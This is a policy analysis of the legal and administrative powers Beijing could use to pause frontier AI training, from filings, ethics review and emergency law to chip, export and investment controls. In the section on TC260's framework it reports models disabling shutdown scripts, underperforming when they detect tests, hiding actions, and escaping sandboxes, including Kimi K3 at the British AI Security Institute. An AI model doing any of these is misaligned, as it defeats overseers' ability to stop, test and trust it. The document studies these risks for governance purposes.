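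Losing user data would probably hurt the chatbot more than frontier research. Conversations show developers where a model fails and what people want from it. Article 11 of the Measures already forbids providers to collect unnecessary personal information or illegally keep inputs that identify a user. The laboratory could keep the conversations it had lawfully stored, and its customers abroad would continue to produce new ones. Much of its reinforcement learning would not need users, because software can check the answers to many mathematics and programming problems.

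A freeze might even speed up training at first by freeing the chips that ran the chatbot, as in Gan's scenario. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent as much computing power as the United States. Developers that short of chips could gain a lot. But a laboratory that rented its chips would have to keep paying for them without the chatbot's revenue.

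The indirect effect is therefore likely to be slow and uneven. A freeze of a few weeks would barely affect a well-funded laboratory's research, while one lasting a year or more could force a start-up to shrink. A freeze would harm the large internet companies least, and would give every developer a reason to move towards business customers and foreign markets, where the filing has less force. Bit Wise already expected some companies to make that move because public products faced higher regulatory hurdles.

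### Published weights

The Measures do not settle whether publishing weights counts as a service to the public. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* asked whether the 2023 draft covered an open-source model that anyone could download and install. The final text does not mention such models. Article 22 includes services provided through APIs "and other means", which a regulator might stretch to cover downloads. But weights do not generate any text until someone runs them, so that person fits the definition of a provider better than the publisher does.

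A February 2025 court decision indirectly supports this reading. As Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation* recounts, a platform let users generate pictures of the fictional hero Ultraman with adapted versions of an open image model. The Hangzhou Internet Court treated the platform as a generative AI service provider and held it liable for contributing to copyright infringement. The court gave weight to the fact that the platform had modified the model, served users directly and made money from the results. A laboratory that only uploads weights may do none of these things. But the case was about copyright, and the court did not decide whether a laboratory has to file a model before publishing it.

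Once the weights are public, the legal question matters much less. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can end all use of it by switching them off, but a downloaded model runs on the user's own hardware and needs nothing further from the developer. The user can copy it, retrain it and pass it on. Deleting the original file from a website does not affect these copies, and Cheung and Wang note that neither the developer nor the regulator can see where they have gone.

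Chinese open models have already spread widely. Cheung and Wang put the number of derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen at more than 100,000 on Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models. Singapore's national AI programme built one of its models on Qwen. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes dozens of models that product developers can now choose from. In July 2026, Moonshot uploaded the full weights of Kimi K3, which had ranked first on a leaderboard for one kind of programming.

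The CAC would still have some control over these copies inside China. A company that uses downloaded weights to run a public chatbot there needs its own filing, which the CAC can refuse. But the CAC cannot easily stop people from running the model privately, and the Measures give it no authority over developers in other countries who train the weights further. A halt in China could therefore prevent future releases, but it could not take away the capabilities of the best model already released.

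An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little at present, because most people lack the computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China's security, and the United States, which has enough, already has stronger models. This argument is reasonable for today's models and for threats to China, but it is weaker when applied to a pause, because a small group might need only a few copies of a model to do serious harm, and hardware keeps improving. Zhipu, the engineer's employer, also benefits from publishing its weights.

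Some Chinese scholars want controls before publication. At a meeting convened by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control. Developers would file basic open-source technology with regulators, while frontier technology would face a security assessment and export controls. Technology central to national security would normally stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban the publication of any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find security flaws in software. Cheung and Wang expect Beijing to adopt some tiered system, but none of these proposals was law in August 2026. Even if they became law, a laboratory barred from publishing a model would still be allowed to train it and use it internally.

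## Rules that reach research and training

A laboratory that loses its filing can keep training because the Interim Measures exclude research that isn't offered to the public as a service. Other Chinese rules cover research. Institutions review the ethics of AI projects, the Cybersecurity Law has an article on AI, the national emergency plan lists AI incidents, and TC260 publishes guidance for developers in its AI Safety Governance Framework. Of these, only ethics review checks individual projects while a model is still in development.

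### Ethics review of AI projects

In China, institutions are mainly responsible for reviewing the ethics of their own research. Geopolitechs traces this arrangement to government opinions from 2022 and general measures from 2023. The industry ministry (MIIT) and nine other departments adopted measures specifically for AI on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial)* (2026), and published them in early April.

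China's AI ethics measures appear to impose real duties, although Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls them a "guideline". The introduction to CSET's translation of the 2025 draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, describes a regulation that applies to technology companies, universities and other organisations that create AI algorithms, models or systems. Each must set up an ethics committee or use an outside one. The committee must confirm that the technology does not endanger lives or undermine the social order led by the Party. Because the duty comes from creating the technology, it applies even if a laboratory keeps its model private.

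Three kinds of project also need a second review by outside experts, as China Electronics News explains:

- systems that combine humans with machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- models, algorithms and applications that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health

The list does not mention computing power or dangerous capabilities. But the model behind a popular chatbot can probably influence public opinion, and an agent that runs industrial equipment would probably count as highly autonomous.

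Suppose Moonshot plans a successor to Kimi K3 and the project is on the list. Moonshot's own committee, or an ethics service centre acting for it, does an initial review. The company then applies to the local authorities, because only central state-owned enterprises and bodies attached to the central government apply directly to a ministry. Local officials assemble a panel of experts, who check whether the initial opinion is reasonable and follows the rules. They reply within 30 days, and the committee or service centre makes the final decision based on their opinion. It then reviews the project, normally at least every six months. If the ethical risks change significantly, the whole process starts again.

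This is the closest thing in China to a permit for frontier research, but it is a weak one. The panel examines another reviewer's opinion rather than testing the model. A pretraining run of a few months could begin and end between two follow-up reviews. The local government that chooses the panel may also be financing the company, since many provinces back local AI companies.

The general measures of 2023 allow an ethics committee to suspend or end a project it has approved. But that committee usually belongs to the institution doing the research, so the company would in effect be ordering itself to stop. Officials have more influence through the panels, because a committee would find it hard to approve a project after government-appointed experts had objected. In theory, Beijing could hold up many projects by telling panels across the country to object, but the procedure was designed to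 judge projects one at a time.

Some developers may be able to skip expert review. According to CnTechPost's *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules* (2026), an activity that already has regulatory approval in its field can be exempt. If the CAC's filing counts as such an approval, a company might argue that it can keep training a filed model without another expert review. The argument would be weaker for an entirely new model, which has no filing yet.

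The review system has barely started. In May 2026, MIIT launched a pilot programme in the provinces and cities that host national AI pilot zones, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). Xinhua linked the programme to algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI, which are not the kinds of danger that would justify a pause. In August, vice minister Xin Guobin said the ministry was organising reviews in several cities, according to Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). There is no public sign that a review has stopped a training run. Reviewers are supposed to consider whether an AI system is controllable, so a committee could raise loss of control.

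### The Cybersecurity Law and emergency powers

The Cybersecurity Law has more legal force than the ethics measures, but its article on AI imposes no specific duties on developers and does not give any authority the power to order a stop. The legislature added the article in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It commits the state to support research on AI theory and algorithms, build up training data and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety oversight.

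The AI article could still support later rules. Chinese ministries usually cite a law as the basis for their regulations, and they could cite this one to require testing of frontier models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated research institute, already does some testing. Zhang and colleagues cite its November 2025 report, which covered 15 code-generating models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and rated two of them high risk. One concern was how often people without expertise could obtain complete code for an attack. Under the AI article alone, a high-risk rating has no legal consequence.

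An older part of the Cybersecurity Law lets officials, with the State Council's approval, restrict network communications in a particular area to deal with a major public security incident. They could use this power to cut off a data centre from its customers, but a training run inside it could continue because it doesn't need the public internet.

The National Emergency Response Plan, which the government released in February 2025, is broader. It guides how officials prepare for and respond to disasters. According to Zhang and colleagues, its list of areas for "mass monitoring and prevention" includes AI security incidents, alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security. They define AI catastrophes as events likely to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, and conclude that the authorities are seriously considering them. That is plausible,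 but one entry in the list is weak evidence, since network data security is also on it and data breaches rarely kill anyone.

The plan directs government bodies and does not regulate companies. The power to stop companies' activities comes from the Emergency Response Law. After a natural disaster, accident or public health emergency, the government in charge of the response can close premises, restrict the use of equipment and suspend business activities that could worsen the harm. These powers apply whether or not a business serves the public, so they could reach a data centre used only for research. If an AI agent escaped from a laboratory and disrupted hospitals, officials would have good grounds to switch off the machines running it.

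Using the law as a precaution would be harder. The law covers sudden events that cause or may cause serious harm. A laboratory that learns from a routine test that its model could help design a pathogen has not had an accident. Officials might still treat the discovery as an emergency at that laboratory, but closing every other frontier laboratory would require a much broader reading of the law. The legislature amended the law in November 2026 without addressing this problem. The text published by Xinhua changes one phrase in Article 29, which now refers to government departments at provincial level and above instead of county level and above.

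TC260 also issued emergency guidelines for generative AI services in September 2025. Zhang and colleagues describe ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. The guidelines cover tampering with models, hidden backdoors and AI-generated cyberattacks, and recommend automatic monitoring of model inputs and outputs. They are advice for companies that run services, so they are less useful when the danger comes from a model still in training.

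### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Chinese authorities have set out their concerns about losing control of AI most fully in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework is not legally binding, so a developer does not break the law just by ignoring it, and officials cannot order a halt based on it alone. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, an associate professor of AI law, describes the latest version as "not mandatory" but as a benchmark that regulators may follow.

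TC260 published version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), this version included the possibility that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, develop self-awareness and seek power. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, added a sudden leap in intelligence to this scenario and made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. The CAC later published an expert's explanation that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), version 2.0 also introduced principles for grading risks.

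The committee released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week. The CAC guided the work, and its data and technical support centre helped draft it, along with research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

#### Self-improving AI and human survival

The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to create better AI, which can then make further improvements faster. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of progress will go beyond what people can predict and control. The Chinese text says that AI has already shown a self-accelerating trend of this kind, although Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, describes it as a trend that AI "may" show.

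The warning matters for a pause because self-improvement would happen mostly inside the developer, where the filing system has little reach. But in the preface, TC260 does not specify how fast AI would have to improve itself before someone should act, and it calls only for attention and vigilance.

One of the framework's principles goes a little further and calls for timely measures against risks to the public's legal rights, the public interest, national security, and human survival and development. But it does not specify who should act, what the measures are, or how serious a risk has to be. A regulator could cite it to support a halt or, just as easily, to ask for more testing.

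The surrounding text makes a halt look less likely. The same principle encourages a tolerant attitude to AI research and recommends regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test new technology under supervision and have room to make mistakes. TC260 calls innovation and development the first priority. It also proposes research into common norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, which suggests it does not think they are ready.

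#### Models that resist shutdown

TC260 lists deception and disobedience among the risks that come from models themselves. To finish a task, a model might break rules, take system permissions without authorisation, deceive its testers or refuse a user's instructions.

In the framework's examples, some models that were told to shut down changed or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with their task. Others detected that they were being tested, then deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Models also broke out of isolated test environments and into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 attributes these examples to industry reports but does not name the models or describe the experiments, so the examples are better evidence of what Chinese authorities take seriously than of how often such behaviour occurs.

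In one example reported by the Straits Times, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a testing sandbox at the British government's AI Security Institute in August 2026, a month before TC260 released version 3.0.

A model that hides its abilities could pass the test meant to trigger a pause, and one that resists shutdown could make an order to stop using it harder to carry out. TC260 writes that such behaviour challenges people's ability to control and interrupt models and to test their safety.

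#### Grading risks and guiding developers

Under version 3.0, the grade of a risk depends on where people use the AI system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. Countermeasures should match the grade. This is a sensible way to compare a film recommendation system with software that controls a power station, but it works less well for an unreleased frontier model, which has few users and may not have a settled purpose. Only the model's intelligence would clearly raise its grade, so this grading could underrate a model that is dangerous mainly because of what it can do inside the laboratory.

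The framework has separate guidelines for developing models, building applications, operating them and using them. The guidelines for developers run to about two pages of the 48-page Chinese text, while an appendix on AI agents takes up about nine. This may be partly because agents have spread quickly over the past year and already have many users.

Officials and experts told state media that developers should build safety into the design, development, launch, operation and retirement of their products, according to CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the framework, described testing throughout this process, with assessments at set stages and extra tests in emergencies. Companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would review them and make spot checks.

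Spot checks during development could alert regulators to a dangerous model before its release. But the framework does not give them a right to enter a laboratory, and official testing still has gaps. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technical support centre, told CCTV News that routine professional testing was still lacking for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. He did not mention tests for self-improvement or resistance to shutdown.

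#### How voluntary guidance could become binding

The filing has already given force to another voluntary TC260 document, the standard for generative AI services. In January 2025, TC260 published a draft plan for technical standards that would put the framework into practice. The CAC could add a shutdown-resistance test from a future standard to the filing, but developers would still be free to train a model before testing it.

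In May 2026, the CAC and other departments also issued guidelines on agents, which call on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The Straits Times reports that the guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and leave the final decision on an agent's autonomous choices to its users. The guidelines are more specific than the framework's broad warnings and closer to engineering requirements, but their purpose is to make agents safer to deploy, and they do not limit how capable a developer may make them.

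The framework serves purposes besides safety. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the yearly updates help the CAC keep its influence over AI policy as other institutions become involved. Version 3.0 also includes a complaint about foreign export controls and treats the loss of chip supplies as a safety risk. The warnings about loss of control may still be sincere, but they alone are not evidence that the CAC would support a halt.

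### Turning thresholds into law

Zhang and colleagues propose combining these pieces in a binding system. Chinese regulators would require tests for catastrophic risks and make every frontier developer maintain a frontier safety policy that sets thresholds and responses in advance. Developers would run the tests at set intervals during research and development to provide early warning.

Zhang and colleagues fit their approach into China's existing emergency system, which has four phases of prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Writing the policy is part of prevention, and the regular tests are part of monitoring. They compare the approach to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, whereas fire escapes only help once a fire has started.

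They also point to foreign rules that could serve as templates for such a mandate. California requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union's code of practice asks developers to define levels of risk, including at least one that current models have not reached, and to estimate when their models might pass the highest level. The code also lets a developer tie extra tests to the amount of computing power used in training. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

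In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a voluntary framework with "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. One red line concerns AI that makes harmful biological agents easier to obtain and spread. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on a model's release or further development, so the framework is more explicit than TC260's about stopping research.

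Zhang and colleagues are probably too optimistic that existing rules will lead to binding capability thresholds. They take the numerical pass rates in the standard for generative AI services as evidence that regulators are willing to set such limits. But those pass rates measure how often a chatbot gives unacceptable answers, and regulators have much less experience measuring whether a model can help build a weapon.

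Requiring developers to have a safety policy would also not be enough for a pause. Developers might choose high thresholds or weak responses, so regulators would need the power to reject a policy and enforce an adequate one. Each policy applies only to the company that adopts it. If one laboratory reached its threshold and stopped, rivals still below theirs could continue until they reached the same point. That might be reasonable if each of them then stopped, but a national pause would need a rule under which one laboratory's result affects them all.

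A general AI law could supply these powers, but China does not have one. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) confirmed this on 4 November, the day after Wang Ruomeng, an official at the economic planning agency, the NDRC, promised faster work on such a law. Wang also promised legislation on data, computing power and algorithms, as well as safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI. Such standards could cover training, but Wang did not mention a power to suspend research and gave no date for the law.

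Justice minister He Rong also announced in March this year that the government would speed up its study of AI legislation, and a foreign ministry official repeated the message at the United Nations in August. The national legislature's standing committee finished its latest session on 6 November without adopting an AI law. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that the committee did ratify an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization.

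## Control of chips, exports, deals and staff

China has no AI law that lets officials suspend research, so a halt would probably have to rely on powers the government holds for other reasons. In the past two years, officials have told companies which chips to buy, drafted licensing rules for sending models abroad, undone a foreign takeover and restricted travel by AI staff. They did so mainly to protect national security or help Chinese industry. Any of these powers could still be used for a pause if it affects training.

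### Chips and data centres

In September 2025, the CAC told large technology companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance, to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D chip and cancel their orders, according to a Financial Times report cited in Vishnoi and Chan's *China orders firms to stop buying Nvidia AI chip, FT Says*. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the chips, which Nvidia had designed to stay within American export limits. Over the summer, officials had already pushed companies to avoid the H20, a weaker chip that Washington had decided to let Nvidia sell in China.

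The CAC acted by informal instruction, an unpublished order or request from officials to companies. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) confirmed the order through people who asked for anonymity because the decision was not public. The Financial Times first wrote that the order covered "all" Nvidia AI chips and then removed the word, as Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) noted in a correction. No legal basis for the order is public. Article 6 of the Interim Measures encourages the use of secure and trustworthy chips but gives officials no power to forbid a purchase.

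It is hard to tell how fully companies obeyed, because American export controls also kept Nvidia's best chips out of China. By November 2025, Nvidia put its share of the Chinese AI chip market at zero, down from 95 percent in 2022, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025).

The H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, provides better evidence. Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Washington had licensed sales to a growing group of Chinese buyers, but deliveries were still negligible, and it mentions continued scrutiny in both capitals. That month, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy a limited number, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's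 *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by mid-August. The chips arrived within weeks of Beijing's permission, which suggests that the largest companies had been waiting for it. These figures would not include smuggled chips.

Companies must now tell officials how many H200s they want and why, and the national total may stay below 200,000. Officials decide on each purchase separately (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The requests could give them early notice of some large training runs, and they could use the same procedure to ration chips again. But they apparently set up this procedure to help developers train models. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming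 for self-sufficiency in chips.

Officials have gone further with data centres that receive state money. In August 2025, they told data centre operators to buy at least half of their chips from Chinese manufacturers, according to PC Gamer's *Raising a digital digit to Nvidia*. By November, new guidance required state-funded projects to use only Chinese chips, two people told Reuters in the report carried by Free Malaysia Today. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along.

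The guidance could affect much of the industry because most Chinese data centres have received some state funding. Such funding for AI data centres has exceeded $100 billion since 2021. Reuters' sources did not name the agency responsible and did not know whether the guidance applied nationwide. In their one example of its effect, a private company put a project in a northwestern province on hold before construction began. The company had planned to use Nvidia chips there.

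The government also has powers over land and electricity. Large construction projects must pass an energy review by the NDRC or its local counterparts before building begins, so officials can delay or refuse a new data centre. State-owned companies run nearly all of the grid, so officials could also disconnect an operating data centre. Local governments did this to cryptocurrency miners in 2021, but there is no known case of officials cutting off an AI developer.

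#### Stopping a run that has already begun

If a laboratory is three weeks into a two-month pretraining run, a ban on buying chips would not affect that run, because the laboratory already has the chips it needs. Refusing permission for a new data centre would affect only later runs.

The guidance on state-funded data centres comes a little closer to a pause, because it made operators remove chips they had already installed. But the known removal orders applied to sites that were far from finished and so unlikely to be training anything. Officials decide case by case and could extend the orders to working data centres, but a laboratory that trained on Huawei chips could still continue.

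Cutting power to the data centre, or ordering its operator to switch off the machines, would stop the training run almost immediately. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so the laboratory would lose little work and could continue later. That suits a temporary pause, but the laboratory could also resume the run at another site unless officials closed that one too. A power cut would also shut down any unrelated services in the same building. Officials would first have to find the run, which can be difficult if a developer wants to hide it.

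Limits on new chips would matter more in a pause lasting years, because without new supplies developers could not build the larger clusters that future models might need. But the instructions on Nvidia chips were partly meant to create demand for Chinese alternatives from Huawei, Cambricon and Alibaba's chip business, T-Head. To limit total computing power, Beijing would have to restrict those chips as well, which would hurt the companies it is trying to help.

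### Sending models abroad

In the month before 8 July 2026, the commerce ministry met leading AI companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The talks covered open and closed models, including unreleased ones, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). NDRC officials also attended. One person familiar with the talks said officials had suggested treating leaks of proprietary AI technology as offences under the national security law and limiting who could fund AI start-ups.

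The ministry was consulting the companies, not giving them orders. FDD (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, describes a proposal for simple licences for weaker models and closer monitoring of stronger ones. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that officials also considered restricting foreign downloads of model weights and transfers of important training data, while leaving online services open.

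On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's export control list, published in English as the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025). Companies may not export technologies in the catalogue's prohibited part and need government permission to export those in its restricted part. The draft has 40 additions in all, including some in biomedicine and solar power, with 14 prohibited and 26 restricted, according to China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026).

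The proposed controls on AI depend partly on a model's data and purpose. According to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, companies could not export large models trained on what China classes as "core data", or AI agents built mainly for defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). It said models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category, would face restrictions whatever their size. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the draft also restricts some techniques for designing AI chips.

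The draft also sets thresholds for large models. According to Yuyuan Tantian, these are more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic calculations) used in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability among the global top ten. The export rules come closer than the filing to defining a frontier model, and the top-ten test would stay current as models improve. To apply the thresholds, officials would need to know how much computing power a developer had used. A Chinese company could still train a model above every threshold, because the controls would apply only when it sent the technology abroad.

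#### Online access and transfer

The draft distinguishes using a Chinese model online from receiving the technology itself. When a bank in Singapore sends questions to DeepSeek through an API, only the questions and answers cross the border. If DeepSeek installs the model on the bank's own servers, the model's weights also cross the border.

The proposed controls would cover that installation but not access through APIs, websites, apps or online software subscriptions, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft also does not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Even a complete ban on exporting restricted models would therefore leave a laboratory with most of its foreign API income.

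The proposal could still help officials stop a dangerous model from being published. The Interim Measures don't make clear whether a developer must file a model before releasing its weights. The export draft would treat the release of a listed open-source technology as an export that needs a licence, but would grant the licence automatically. Officials could presumably end automatic licensing for a model they considered dangerous, though there is no evidence that they plan to.

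Registration began immediately, while the ministries were still collecting comments on the draft. A consultant quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026) said it applied even to exports already under way. By 22 October, six days after the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and received permission for open-source releases and overseas licensing. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) attributes this to Yuyuan Tantian and says neither company immediately replied to questions. Their quick registration is a good sign of compliance, but they had reason to cooperate because they wanted to keep expanding abroad. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that foreigners could already use DeepSeek's models, so the permission mainly concerned transfers of the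 technology.

The system may work less smoothly when officials face difficult judgments. Chinese researchers have called the management of the export catalogue "weak", opaque and slow, according to notes published by Personal Learnings. Approving two well-known companies within a week does not show whether officials can examine a dangerous model and refuse it.

The commerce ministry gave a partly safety-related reason for the controls. It wanted to prevent misuse of AI, including systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own and could threaten critical infrastructure. In the July talks, officials had worried that Mythos, Anthropic's model for cybersecurity work, could exploit flaws in Chinese software. Export controls limit who receives a model, but they do not address harm it could cause while its developer is testing or using it in China.

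### Takeovers and travel

In December 2025, Meta announced its purchase of the AI start-up Manus for about $2 billion. The commerce ministry opened an investigation in January, according to *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026). In April, the NDRC ordered Meta to undo the deal. The decision came from the office that reviews foreign investment for national security, according to a note accompanying *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

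Manus had moved its headquarters to Singapore before the deal but still had affiliates in China. Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI* (2026), a digest of Chinese AI news, says that officials relied on rules for foreign investment reviews, technology exports and data exports, and stressed the Chinese origin of Manus's core technology. If that account is right, a developer that keeps people and affiliates in China cannot escape Beijing's authority just by registering abroad. The authorities also investigated other start-ups that had moved abroad, and in June they tightened rules on overseas deals involving Chinese technology or data.

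Reuters' July account, published by The Straits Times, describes the order but not how far Meta and Manus had complied with it. Undoing a takeover is also different from stopping research, because the NDRC changed who could own Manus while the company could continue developing its agents. The order came about three months after the investigation began, which would be slow for an emergency at a laboratory but might be acceptable for a planned pause.

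The government has also extended its curbs on foreign travel to leading AI specialists at private companies, according to The Straits Times. The curbs appear to be informal, though Chinese law lets government departments stop citizens from leaving if their departure might endanger national security. It is unclear which agency is responsible, how many people are affected and how widely the curbs are followed.

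Travel limits would not stop anyone from training a model in China. They might even help Chinese developers by making it harder for their experts to leave for foreign competitors. During a pause, however, they could prevent researchers from taking their knowledge to a laboratory in a country that had not paused.

### Chips in other countries

Beijing can disconnect a data centre in China but not one in Southeast Asia or the United States. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that Chinese companies get around American chip controls by renting computing power through the cloud. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* treats training abroad as one of several established ways Chinese developers have adapted to the controls, though the controls still measurably burden them.

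Beijing also keeps many H200 chips out of mainland data centres. James writes that each licensed company may buy up to 100,000 under its American permit but must keep most of them outside the mainland. ByteDance and Tencent had therefore received only about a tenth of that maximum by August. The chips kept outside the mainland must stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

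Beijing still has authority over a Chinese company that trains a model abroad. Officials could tell its executives to stop the run, and the Manus case suggests they are willing to pursue companies beyond the border. The export rules might also help, since the October draft offers simplified licences to Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad, and officials could refuse those licences. It is less clear whether the draft would cover a company that rents foreign servers to train an entirely new model. A company could also hide such a run from Beijing more easily than a run in China.

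Washington has more direct control over these foreign data centres because many use American chips. American rules already limited chip purchases by Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, and in June 2026 the US government issued guidance on those rules. Lawyers quoted in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) considered the guidance more a clarification than a new restriction. Renting remote access to chips was harder to control because the Chinese customer never owned them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes growing congressional interest in restricting such access.

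By early November 2026, Nvidia had reportedly told foreign cloud providers that at least 51 percent of their revenue must come from outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). A provider that meets this threshold could still earn up to 49 percent of its revenue from Chinese customers, so the limit may reduce their renting of chips without ending it.

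If the United States tightens its limits on renting computing power, Chinese developers will probably move more training back to China, where Beijing can inspect data centres and disconnect them. That would make a Chinese halt easier to enforce, although this is not the purpose of the limits. Until then, Beijing would have to rely on developers to obey or foreign governments to help to stop training runs abroad.

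### Using these powers for a safety halt

The powers differ most in whether they can affect training that has already started.

| Power | Agency | Legal basis | Speed | Known compliance | Could it stop a run under way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions not to buy chips | CAC | None made public | Days | Apparently high among large companies | No |
| H200 purchase approvals | Not named | Case-by-case import licences | Weeks | Large companies appear to have waited | No |
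| Chinese chips in state-funded data centres | Not named | Unpublished guidance | Weeks | One suspended project reported | Only if extended to working sites |
| Refusal of a new data centre | NDRC and local counterparts | Energy review | Before construction | No known safety case | No |
| Disconnection from the grid | Local governments and grid companies | Depends on the grounds used | Minutes once ordered | Untested on AI developers | Yes |
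| Controls on exporting models | Commerce and science ministries | Export catalogue and registration notice | Registration immediate | Two companies registered within six days | No |
| Order to undo the Manus deal | NDRC | Foreign investment review and export rules | About three months | Unclear | No |
| Staff travel limits | Unclear | Apparently informal | Unclear | Unclear | No |

Beijing can clearly hold back its leading developers without new legislation. The best evidence is the H200 case, in which companies short of computing power had American permission to buy chips but still appear to have waited for Beijing's approval. If officials directly ordered the same companies to stop a training run, they would be very unlikely to refuse openly.

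But most of these measures left companies with an alternative. A company that cancelled an Nvidia order could buy Chinese chips or rent foreign ones, and a company that registered its exports could keep selling abroad. A pause on frontier training would offer no such alternative, so developers would have a stronger reason to cheat. Cheating would also be harder to detect, because a training run can take place entirely inside a company's own data centre, whereas a large chip order involves a supplier and usually a shipment.

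Officials discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips to make China less dependent on American technology and strengthen its AI industry in the long run. When the shortage of chips threatened training, they let companies buy some H200s. A safety halt would require officials to keep restricting developers even as the country's AI progress slowed. The chip and export measures show that Beijing can give its largest AI companies orders and expect a quick response, but they provide little evidence that it could keep all of them from training for months.

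## Earlier halts ordered by Beijing and how well they held

Beijing has more experience halting other industries than AI. Video-game regulators twice stopped issuing licences for months while studios kept developing games. This is the closest parallel to a freeze on AI filings. Officials also closed sites full of computers when they banned cryptocurrency mining, and halted research after a scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies. In 2026 they suspended some AI products, including driverless taxis in one city.

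### Video-game licences

Every game needs official approval before sale in mainland China, as Sixth Tone explains. From 28 March 2018, regulators approved no new titles, according to ExchangeWire's *China's Government Ends 9-Month Freeze on New Game Approvals*. The government had just created a new media regulator, but it never clearly explained the freeze. TheGamingEconomy's *Chinese Gaming Giants’ Overseas Revenues Skyrocket, Chinese Government Reinstates Game Approvals Freeze* mentions hints about addiction, unsuitable content and damage to children's eyesight.

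The freeze affected only new approvals. Studios could still develop games, submit them for review, and launch any title approved before 28 March. Existing games stayed online, and most seem to have earned money as usual.

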